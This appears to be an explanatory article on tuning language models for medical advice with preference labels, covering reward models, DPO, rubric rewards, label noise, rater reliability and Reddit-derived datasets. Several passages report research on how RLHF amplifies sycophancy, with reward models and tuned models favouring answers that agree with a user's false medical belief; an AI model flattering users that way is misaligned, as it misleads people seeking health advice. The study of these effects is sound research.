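# Tuning language models for medical advice on human preferences, and how far crowd-sourced labels can be trusted

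## How models are tuned on preferences, and who supplies the labels

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In its first round of training, on a very large amount of text, it picks up a lot of medical knowledge and a fair amount of false medical information, but it doesn't learn to answer questions consistently well. Developers therefore train it further. In preference tuning, they collect judgments that one answer to a question is better than another, then adjust the model to make answers like the better one more likely.

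A preference label is a judgment about which of two answers to a question is better. The question together with its chosen and rejected answers is a preference pair. For health questions, the labels come from physicians, ordinary users, votes on internet forums and other AI models, and labels from different sources often conflict.

### One question, two answers

Suppose someone has had a sore throat and a fever for three days, and asks whether to take antibiotic tablets left over from last year. Answer A says, "No. Most sore throats are viral, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses." Answer B opens with sympathy. It also advises against the tablets, but falsely claims that they go inert within months of opening the packet. It then suggests rest and warm drinks, and urgent care if the person struggles to breathe or can't swallow fluids.

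A is more correct, and B's error matters because a reader could conclude that a fresh packet would help. B is more empathetic and arguably safer, because A leaves out the warning signs. Either could be judged clearer, since A answers in one word and B tells the person what to do next. A rater who gives a single label has to combine these judgements into one choice, and the label doesn't record how. If the rater picks B, the sympathy, the warning signs and the claim about inert tablets all count as parts of the better answer.

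### Learning from examples, then from comparisons

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Someone writes a good reply to a question, and the training algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters to make each token of that reply more probable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used SFT with about 13,000 prompts as the first step in building InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

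Examples show a model what to write but not what to avoid, and picking the better of two answers takes less work than writing a good one. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared imitating examples with learning from comparisons. Learning from comparisons did much better where quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries of an article, but helped very little where an answer was either right or wrong, as with computer code that passes or fails its tests. Health answers involve both kinds of quality. B's claim about the tablets is false, while its warmth and usefulness are matters of degree.

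To learn from comparisons, developers need a way to turn choices into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if seven raters in ten prefer B, the best-fitting scores put B ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

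A reward model is a network trained to produce these scores. Developers typically take a copy of the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and train it to reduce −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the preference pairs, using the natural logarithm. A pair adds 0.36 to this loss if the chosen answer scores 0.85 higher than the rejected one, and 1.21 if it scores 0.85 lower. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The resulting reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers whose rankings they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

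Bradley-Terry assumes that all raters share the same underlying score for each answer. In the sore-throat example, a 70–30 split could come from ten raters who are each a bit unsure, or from seven who care most about warmth and three who care most about accuracy. The model fits the same score gap in both cases.

### Reinforcement learning with a brake

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning puts it to use. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process can push the model toward odd text that happens to score well, because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to what its raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Writing π for the probability that the model in training gives an answer and π₀ for the probability under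 the starting model, the quantity to maximize is the average of

r(answer) − β · log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was before tuning loses 0.46 from its reward, since the natural log of 100 is about 4.6. The log-ratio in the penalty, averaged over answers, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

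### Direct preference optimization

Running a reward model and a reinforcement learning loop takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

The derivation is short. The penalized objective above has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability is π₀(answer) · e^(r/β) / Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that question add up to one. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

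r(answer) = β · log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)] + β · log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, and both answers respond to the same question, so Z cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

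Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training raises the chosen answer's log-ratio by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, the chosen answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to about 0.474. The pair also has less influence on further training, because DPO weights each pair by how badly the model still ranks it, and that weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

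The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. If the chosen answer's log-ratio fell by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 6, the loss would again be 0.474, even though the model would now be less likely to give either answer. The formula also contains nothing about medicine, so at the start of training a wrong label changes the model as much as a right one.

Researchers have used DPO on clinical software as well as chatbots. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) lists a case in which researchers used it to stop a system that drafts radiology reports from inventing comparisons with earlier scans.

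### Rubrics as an alternative reward

A developer can avoid the single forced choice by grading each answer against a rubric, a list of checkable criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training signal. In the simplest version an AI judge (a language model that compares or grades answers) marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all of them. Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. An invented rubric for the sore-throat question, using those weights, would work like this:

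| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against the leftover tablets | 1.0 | met | met |
| Names signs that call for urgent care | 1.0 | unmet | met |
| Avoids false statements about medicines | 0.9 | met | unmet |
| Explains that antibiotics don't act on viruses | 0.7 | met | unmet |
| Acknowledges how the person feels | 0.3 | unmet | met |
| Reward | 3.9 in total | 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67 | 2.3 / 3.9 = 0.59 |

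A scores higher. But if the rubric's writer had treated the explanation about viruses as optional, with a weight of 0.3, B would have won by 0.66 to 0.63. There is still a trade-off between accuracy and warmth, but it is now written down in the weights, where people can read and dispute it.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This avoids hand-set weights and gave somewhat better models, but it makes the trade-off hard to see again. A language model wrote most of their rubrics from reference answers. Physicians instead wrote the criteria for *HealthBench*, OpenAI's 2025 test of 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark, counts 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods,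 treats tasks with no checkable right answer as the more demanding use of rubric rewards, and open-ended health advice is largely that kind of task.

### Who supplies the labels

Physicians can judge whether an answer is true and whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses for accuracy, clarity, completeness, caution and usefulness. But Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, reviewed methods for grading machine-written medical summaries and found that clinicians' schedules make frequent, rapid evaluation impractical. They add that raters' backgrounds and experience can significantly affect how they read a text.

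Physician labels can cost surprisingly little. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 physicians to work on 7,034 preference pairs and report 632 hours at $24 an hour, about $15,200 in all. The hours average a little over five minutes per pair. Three physicians labeled each pair, and at least two more reviews went into its rubric, so if the 632 hours cover all of that work, each reading took about a minute.

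Lay raters, people without medical training, are far easier to find. Some are paid contractors and some are chatbot users who click on the answer they prefer. They usually answer a general question about helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training labels from about 40 contractors, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A contractor following the training priority could reasonably pick answer B. Lay labels save money and clinicians' time, but the raters may not be able to check the medicine, and raters in a hurry can miss other differences too. In head-to-head tests by Askell and colleagues, crowdworkers' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers blamed the raters' thin instructions and incentive to finish quickly,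 and did not think the two largest models were equally good.

Forum votes require no recruitment and cost almost nothing to collect, but it is harder to work out what they measure. Readers of a site such as Reddit vote comments up or down, and the forum vote score is the upvotes minus the downvotes. Nobody tells these readers what to judge, so a vote might mean that a comment is accurate, kind or funny, or that it matches what the reader already believed. Some medical forums also mark physician-tagged replies, which are written by users whose credentials the moderators say they have checked.

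AI judges can answer whatever the prompt asks, at any hour, for the cost of the computation, but the effect of their errors is harder to estimate. Lyu and colleagues needed a judge to mark rubric criteria during training, and tested several sizes of the Qwen3 model on 11,446 such marks, measuring how often each agreed with GPT-4.1, another AI judge. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed 76.4% of the time, the 32-billion version 87.6% and the 235-billion version 87.9%, so they chose the 32-billion version.

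### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people choosing at random between two answers will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two physicians label 100 pairs of answers and each picks the first answer half the time, they would be expected to agree on 50 pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 75, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.5. If both instead pick the longer answer 90% of the time, the agreement expected by chance rises to 82 pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so agreeing on 85 gives a kappa of only 0.17.

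The physicians in *ClinAlign* reached a kappa of 0.47, which Lyu and colleagues call moderate. All three agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. With only two options, that would normally give a kappa of 0.40 at best, so either the physicians could also declare a tie or one of the figures is wrong. The same physicians matched the original users' labels 60 to 64% of the time. They therefore agreed with each other more than with users by six to ten percentage points, a smaller gap than one might expect from the difference in training.

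### From forum votes to physicians' rubrics

Learning from human comparisons began with simulated robots and Atari games. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, stress how much changed when the technique moved to language. Control problems usually have a clear definition of success and a fixed reward, whereas people's preferences change over time and a reward model has to merge many people's preferences into one function.

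Forums were an early source of comparisons for language models. In 2021 Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted it, so an accepted answer with 15 upvotes scored 5. They made another 1.1 million pairs from Reddit by matching two comments in the same thread and labeling the one with more upvotes as better, using only communities they considered high quality. None of these communities was a medical advice forum; the closest were about fitness, skin care and cheap healthy eating.

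They trained models on these votes before training them on smaller sets of more careful comparisons, which reduced the number of expensive labels the models needed. Preference models transferred better when the first stage labeled one item in each pair "good" and the other "bad" than when it kthe ranking was kept, with accuracy about five percentage points higher with 500 later pairs and two points higher with 5,000. The researchers suspected that the models had to unlearn part of the forums' ranking, which is a reason not to take the votes too literally. The results are decent evidence that votes contain a general signal about quality, but they don't show that votes track medical truth.

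Google used physicians' rankings only to evaluate Med-PaLM 2. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) trained the model by SFT on about 193,000 exam questions and 64 examples from sets of consumer health questions, weighting the 64 to make up a quarter of the mix. Physicians then compared the model's answers to 1,066 consumer questions with other physicians' answers along nine axes, with ties allowed. On four axes, they judged which answer better reflected medical consensus, showed better reading comprehension, recalled knowledge better and reasoned better. On the other five, they judged which answer contained more that it shouldn't, left out more that was important, was biased toward a demographic group, could do more severe harm, and was more likely to do harm.

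The model did better on eight of the nine axes and worse on inaccurate or irrelevant content. Because each axis had its own question, the results can show that an answer was better on consensus but worse on omissions. No axis covered empathy, which Singhal and colleagues list among the dimensions worth adding. They reported good to very good agreement among physicians who rated answers one at a time, with kappas above 0.6 and mostly above 0.8, but did not measure agreement on the rankings.

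Since then, physicians' judgments have moved from evaluation into training. *ClinAlign*, published in February 2026, combines nearly every source of labels. Lyu and colleagues started from 103,575 general queries with paired answers and existing preference labels, and had GPT-5.1 pick out the 7,034 medical ones. Physicians then relabeled those pairs. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric from each majority verdict, one physician corrected the draft, and a second had to approve the changes; three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. The team then used the rubrics for reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B scoring answers against their criteria.

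Physicians could not do this for every question, so the team condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles. One principle, for cases that need an in-person examination, is to state the limits of remote advice and avoid a definitive diagnosis. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions.

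## What theory says about noisy and biased labels

A wrong preference label can come from chance or from a tendency that many raters share. A tired physician sometimes clicks on the wrong answer, but over thousands of pairs such slips occur in both directions and mostly cancel out. If raters tend to favor the warmer answer even when it is wrong, their mistakes all favor the same kind of answer, so collecting more labels doesn't cancel them out.

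### Random errors

The simplest model of chance error gives every label the same probability e of coming out reversed. If a fraction p of error-free labels would favor answer A, the fraction that actually favor it is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

A's lead over an even split is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e. If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the labels favor A 68% of the time, so the lead falls from 30 points to 18. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on noise-tolerant preference tuning, proves that random flips pull DPO's best-fitting solution toward an even split by exactly this amount. In the example above, the reward gap between the two answers falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The better answer still has the higher reward as long as e is below 0.5.

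A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The random scatter in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so at an error rate of e, matching the reliability of error-free data takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan derived the same factor in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) for a noise-corrected version of DPO, using a simplified model of how a language model learns.

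Experiments fit this theory fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports how often reward models trained on partly random labels pick the better of two answers in RewardBench, a test where guessing scores about 50%. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three-quarters and 53.2% with all of them. A random label is still right half the time, so making three-quarters of the labels random gives an e of 0.375, which leaves only a quarter of the signal. Accuracy fell most on hard chat questions, from 67.8% with a quarter of the labels random to 54.8% with three-quarters.

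### What a physician's label is worth

The same formula gives a rough exchange rate between physicians' labels and users' labels. It needs only two figures from the relabeling by Lyu and colleagues: the 55.2% of pairs on which all three physicians agreed, and the physicians' match with users' labels, about 62%. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that each physician finds it with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They are unanimous when all three are right or all three are wrong:

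q³ + (1 − q)³ = 0.552

This gives a q of about 0.82, and a majority of three would then be right about 91% of the time. If a user is right with probability u, a physician and a user match when both are right or both are wrong:

qu + (1 − q)(1 − u) = 0.62

So u is about 0.69. The error rates are 18% for a physician and 31% for a user, which makes one physician label worth about 2.8 user labels. Physician labels are therefore the better buy only if they cost less than 2.8 times as much as user labels. But the match rates ranged from 60% to 64%, and the ratio falls from 4.1 to 2.1 across that range.

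Under these assumptions, the majority label of three physicians carries only about 1.7 times as much information as a single physician's label, for three times the work. A developer who accepted the assumptions would have the three physicians label three different pairs instead.

There are good reasons not to trust it. Physicians learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, so an outdated guideline could lead all three to the same wrong answer. Prompts also vary in difficulty, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous ones draw more disagreement. Each row below would produce the observed 55.2% unanimity.

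| Assumption | One physician is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, all pairs equally hard | 82% | 91% |
| All three make the same mistake on 10% of pairs, with independent errors elsewhere | 71% | 80% |
| 40% of pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, the second and third physicians add no information, and a developer can't tell from the unanimity rate alone which row is closest to the truth.

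A pair of answers may also have no single right choice. On the sore-throat question, one physician might care most about an accurate account of the tablets and another about the warning signs, and neither would be wrong. Part of the 18% "error" would then be a difference in priorities. The exchange rate of 2.8 user labels to one physician label also assumes that users are judging the same thing as physicians, only less accurately. If users care more about warmth, most of their labels will favor the warmer answer, however many a developer collects.

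### Bias that more labels can't remove

Suppose raters like warmth enough to give answer B, which makes the false claim about inert tablets, a reward 0.3 higher than answer A's. Each label then favors B only 57% of the time. A majority of 11 such raters would pick A about 31% of the time, a majority of 101 about 7% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 roughly one time in a million. Adding labels gives a more precise measure of the raters' preference, which is for the wrong answer.

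Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe the general case in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that uses a reward model.) If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose working conditions shift their preferences by δ, the average preference shifts by f × δ, however many labels are collected. They are concerned that stressed raters may come to prefer immediate emotional validation. This is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and they have not measured such a shift in preference data.

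Raters who share conditions also supply less evidence than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. This loss of precision is separate from the shift, since a shared bias would move the average even if every rater worked alone.

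Optimization can then turn a slight bias into a strong one. The best solution to the penalized objective weights each answer by e^(r/β), so with β at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.3 for B multiplies its odds against A by e³, or about 20. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model picks B about 95% of the time. With β at 1, it would pick B 57% of the time, just as the raters did. The starting model also matters. If it was ten times as likely to give A as B, B would still lead after tuning with β at 0.1, but only by 67% to 33%. DPO is designed to reach the same solution, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

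Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when tuning on human preferences increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Under gentle optimization, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. With unlimited data and a reward model able to match raters' choices, whether agreement earns more reward depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer it to correction.

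Log-odds give extra weight to lopsided comparisons. If the agreeing answer gets 60% of the vote in nine comparisons and 2% in a tenth comparison, its average share is 54%, but its average log-odds are slightly negative. A few comparisons in which physicians almost always reject dangerous reassurance could therefore outweigh a larger number of mild preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the bias in public reward models. They added a user's mistake to each of a set of general factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic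 on the rest. The questions weren't medical, so the 30–40% may not carry over to health advice, but the test supports the predicted direction of the effect.

They suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also labels the answers, because someone whose question rests on a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. They didn't test this. If they are right, chatbot users' clicks on answers to their own health questions are riskier to train on than the same number of labels from strangers.

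The reward model can also exaggerate a bias before optimization begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a test for this, in which researchers vary a feature of the answers that shouldn't matter and compare how strongly it correlates with people's choices and with the reward model's. A stronger correlation with the model's choices suggests that the model relies on the feature too much.

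### Training losses that allow for errors

Several remedies change the DPO loss. Write L for the ordinary loss on a pair as labeled, and L′ for the loss with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Chowdhury and colleagues compare two versions:

conservative loss = (1 − e)L + eL′

robust loss = [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

The pair in the earlier DPO example has an L of 0.474 and an L′ of 0.974, so with e at 0.2 its conservative loss is 0.574 and its robust loss is 0.307. The conservative version stops the model from becoming too sure of any one label. Its loss on this pair is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning, whereas the plain DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The robust version is meant to undo the flips, because its average over random errors equals the loss that clean labels would have given. It pushes the model harder toward the chosen answer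 in every pair, including the mislabeled ones, and relies on most labels being correct.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the robust loss on artificial noise by training a small model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the robust loss, the same as for DPO on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for the conservative loss. On real conversations, with e set to 0.1, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose by 51% over its starting point with the robust loss, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with the conservative loss.

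Results on forum votes were much worse. In *VPO*, Cho, Park and Lee (2024) trained models on votes for Reddit comments and had an AI judge compare each with the SFT model it started from. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned with plain DPO won only 42% of the time, so tuning had made it worse. The robust loss lowered the win rate to 37% or 40%, depending on e, and the conservative loss gave 42% or 48%. On a smaller model, neither correction beat plain DPO.

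Developers rarely know the error rate e. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their theory and suggest tuning it on held-out data in practice. A single rate also ignores that some questions are harder than others. Bias is a more serious problem. If labels favor the wrong answer 57% of the time because it is worded more warmly, a correction with e set to 0.2 treats that figure as a preference that random errors have pulled toward 50%, and raises it to 62%. At a β of 0.1, the tuned model would then choose the wrong answer over 99% of the time, compared with 95% without the correction.

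*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistent judgments of harm in its experiments were biased toward permissiveness. It argues that standard noise models handle this kind of bias poorly.

### Using votes and confidence

Vote counts offer a way to vary the error rate from pair to pair. In the *VPO* method, if the two answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the target probability that the first is better is

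(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c moves the target closer to an even split when counts are small. With c = 1, a split of 101 to 9 gives a target of 0.91, 14 to 9 gives 0.60, and 15 to 14 gives 0.52. Plain DPO would treat all three preferences as certain. Using these targets in the loss has the same effect as using the conservative version of DPO with a separate e for each pair, here 0.09, 0.40 and 0.48.

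In Cho and colleagues' Reddit experiment, the method raised the LLaMA model's win rate from 42% to 52%, mostly by undoing the damage that tuning on votes had done. On the smaller model, it gained only half a point over plain DPO, well within the margin of error.

The formula also treats votes as independent judgments of the same comparison, but forum readers vote on comments one at a time and may never see the alternative. If a friendly but false comment gets 101 votes and its correction gets 9, the target for the false comment is still 0.91.

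Another option is to keep only the labels that look certain. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small models on some human labels, used them to label the remaining pairs, and then tuned larger models on the 30% of those pairs where the small models were most confident. These larger models did better than ones trained on the human labels for all the remaining pairs. However, each figure came from a single run, and another reward model did the scoring. A model can also be confident because it has learned a simple cue such as warmth, in which case filtering would keep the biased pairs and discard the difficult medical ones.

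*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering labels by the raters' stated confidence. The tuned model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on one general test but fell from 39.5% to 38.7% on another.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A developer who knows which rater gave each label can try to work out whom to trust. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, extend Bradley-Terry by giving each rater a reliability a:

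P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(a · (r(A) − r(B)))

A rater with a value of 1 is ideal, one with 0 picks at random, and one with −1 consistently picks the worse answer. The algorithm starts with a guess, estimates each rater's reliability from the current scores, updates the scores with more weight on reliable raters, and repeats until the estimates settle. An earlier model, Crowd-BT, instead gives each rater a probability of reporting the true preference rather than its reverse.

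On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, modeling rater reliability raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Careless workers had already been screened out of that dataset with easy test questions. On 11,763 judgments of how hard passages were to read, Crowd-BT reached 70.0%, against 68.0% for plain Bradley-Terry. The benefit was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters, because plain Bradley-Terry deteriorated sharply while the reliability models held up. These models look more useful for an unscreened crowd than for a panel of vetted physicians.

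Huang and colleagues applied the idea to DPO. Their method estimates how often each rater confuses a win, a loss and a tie, infers the most likely true label, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. In a dataset with 227 raters, the method increased the share of pairs judged to be ties from 12% to 29% and left those pairs out. It raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the first of the two general tests from 43.7% to 46.6%, but the rate for a different 7-billion-parameter model on the same test fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Many of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

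Preference labels are hard for these methods to use because they usually offer only two options. *REALM* (2026) estimates each rater's expertise without known right answers, and it ranked raters correctly in all 15 of its tests. On tasks with more than two options, it estimated a reliable rater's expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99, against a true value of 0.9, but on a two-option task its estimate was only 0.28.

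*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing every reward and every rater's reliability fits the data equally well. Likewise, the equations in the physician calculation also hold if physicians are right 18% of the time and users 31%, a solution that common sense rules out but the labels alone can't. In a mixed crowd, if most lay raters prefer warm answers, the algorithm could treat their preference as correct and rate the physicians who disagree as less reliable. Questions with known answers can anchor the estimates, and Crowd-BT uses a set of them to initialize its reliability scores.

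Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the bias itself by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops tuning from increasing sycophancy while changing the tuned model as little as possible. To apply it, a developer must reliably detect both the false belief and the agreement, and Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the complete method. In the warmth example, the equivalent penalty would be 0.3, which would return the tuned model to its starting point, where it gave the wrong answer half the time.

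## Forum answers and votes checked against medical knowledge

A developer can turn a forum thread into training data in two ways. A question and one answer can serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so any medical errors in the answer matter. Two answers with different vote scores can form a preference pair, and then it also matters whether readers tend to vote for the more accurate one.

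### Turning votes into preference pairs

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) is a public dataset of 385,563 preference pairs from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Its pairs about human medicine come mainly from r/AskDocs, where people describe their symptoms and anyone can reply, including physicians tagged by moderators. Stanford's dataset card, last updated in March 2023, lists 7,219 pairs from r/AskDocs, or 1.9% of the total.

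SHP labels a comment as preferred if it appeared later than another comment on the same post and still has a higher score. The rule exists because early comments get more votes simply by being seen more. Suppose 1,000 people see an early comment and 4% of them upvote it, while 300 people see a later comment and 10% upvote it. The early comment leads by 40 votes to 30, even though the people who saw the later one liked it more. SHP leaves this pair out, because the head start could explain the lead. If the later comment had finished ahead despite its smaller audience, SHP would have kept the pair and labeled the later comment as chosen. (One line in the card's list of conditions has the order the wrong way round, but the introduction and the definition of the timestamp field both put the preferred comment later.)

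Under this rule, the first comment on a post can only be a rejected answer, and the last can only be a chosen one. If comments posted at 9:00, 11:00 and 15:00 score 40, 55 and 12, the thread yields a single pair, in which the 11:00 comment beats the 9:00 one. Suppose someone describes crushing chest pain and a physician, replying first, tells them to call an ambulance. If no later comment outscores that reply, SHP leaves it out, and if one does, SHP labels the reply as the worse answer. A model could also learn to favor features that are merely typical of late comments, such as summarizing what others have said.

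Votes follow patterns that a model can learn. A 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on SHP and on Anthropic's helpfulness data picked the preferred answer in 72.8% of the test pairs. Stanford's researchers found that, on the cooking pairs, it helped to train only on pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other, and to use at most five pairs per post. Without that cap, a post with 50 comments could supply up to 1,225 overlapping pairs.

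The SHP dataset card warns that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no source. It also advises against using SHP to reduce harm, because the labels measure helpfulness and the dataset lacks the toxic content a model would need to learn from. These limitations are serious for health advice, where accuracy and harm matter most.

### Collections of physicians' answers

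MedRedQA avoids comparisons between physicians and lay users by keeping only physicians' answers. It contains 51,000 question-answer pairs posted on r/AskDocs between July 2013 and April 2022. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset includes only the physician's reply with the most votes for each question. Selection therefore depends first on the moderators' checks of whose answers are eligible, then on votes. With one answer per question, the dataset suits SFT and testing, but a developer who wanted preference pairs would need a second answer from elsewhere.

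Researchers still use MedRedQA. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), which studied models that look up biomedical literature before answering, took 1,000 test questions from it. Only about 1,000 of the dataset's 51,000 entries come with evidence from PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, so for about 98% of them readers have only the physician's answer to rely on.

Researchers disagree about what the votes show. *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2025) treats high scores as a consensus on the relevance and quality of the answers. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, ignored vote scores when they picked 300 r/AskDocs questions for a test of factual accuracy, because they thought the scores would favor popular answers over informative ones. They identified physicians by 113 professional tags and, if several physicians had replied,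 took the earliest or most prominently marked reply. Neither group tested its assumption, but ignoring the votes is the safer choice for an accuracy test because it doesn't assume that popular answers are good.

A physician's correct reply on the forum can also be misleading as training data. A physician who diagnoses a rash from a photo may be right, but a model trained on the text alone learns to give a confident diagnosis without seeing the rash. Sambara and colleagues removed entries that referred to images, entries whose questions had been edited, and entries with fewer than ten words in the question or the reply, which left 33,090 pairs, about 65% of the original 51,000.

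In the same study, GPT-5 searched the remaining pairs for cases in which the physician corrected a false assumption instead of answering the question as asked, and further screening left 1,103. In one example, a person whose smart ring recorded a resting heart rate of 20 beats per minute asks about a chest workup. The physician replies that the reading is probably wrong, because at that rate the person would be unresponsive. A physician reviewed 300 of the flagged cases and found only seven that didn't belong. Replies like these are useful examples for a model that might otherwise accept a user's false assumptions.

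HealthCareMagic and iCliniq are websites where patients put questions to doctors. Datasets built from them pair each question with one doctor's answer, so they suit SFT but contain no preferences. Papers also use the same name for different data. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) used 465 question-answer pairs from iCliniq, whereas *MedLM* (2024) applies the name to 29,752 pairs from four sites, including WebMD. HealthCareMagic is part of a larger collection called MedDialog. *Medical Question Understanding and Answering with Knowledge Grounding and Semantic Self-Supervision* (2022) took 226,405 patient questions from it, each with a one-sentence summary, to study question summarization. Readers who know only that a model was trained on "iCliniq" or "HealthCareMagic" therefore know little about how much medical advice was in the training data or who wrote it.

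### Who answers, and who gets an answer

The proportion of answers that come from professionals varies widely between forums. *AskDoc* (Gupta, 2025) counted posts and comments on Reddit's r/AskDocs, and *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for r/medical_advice.

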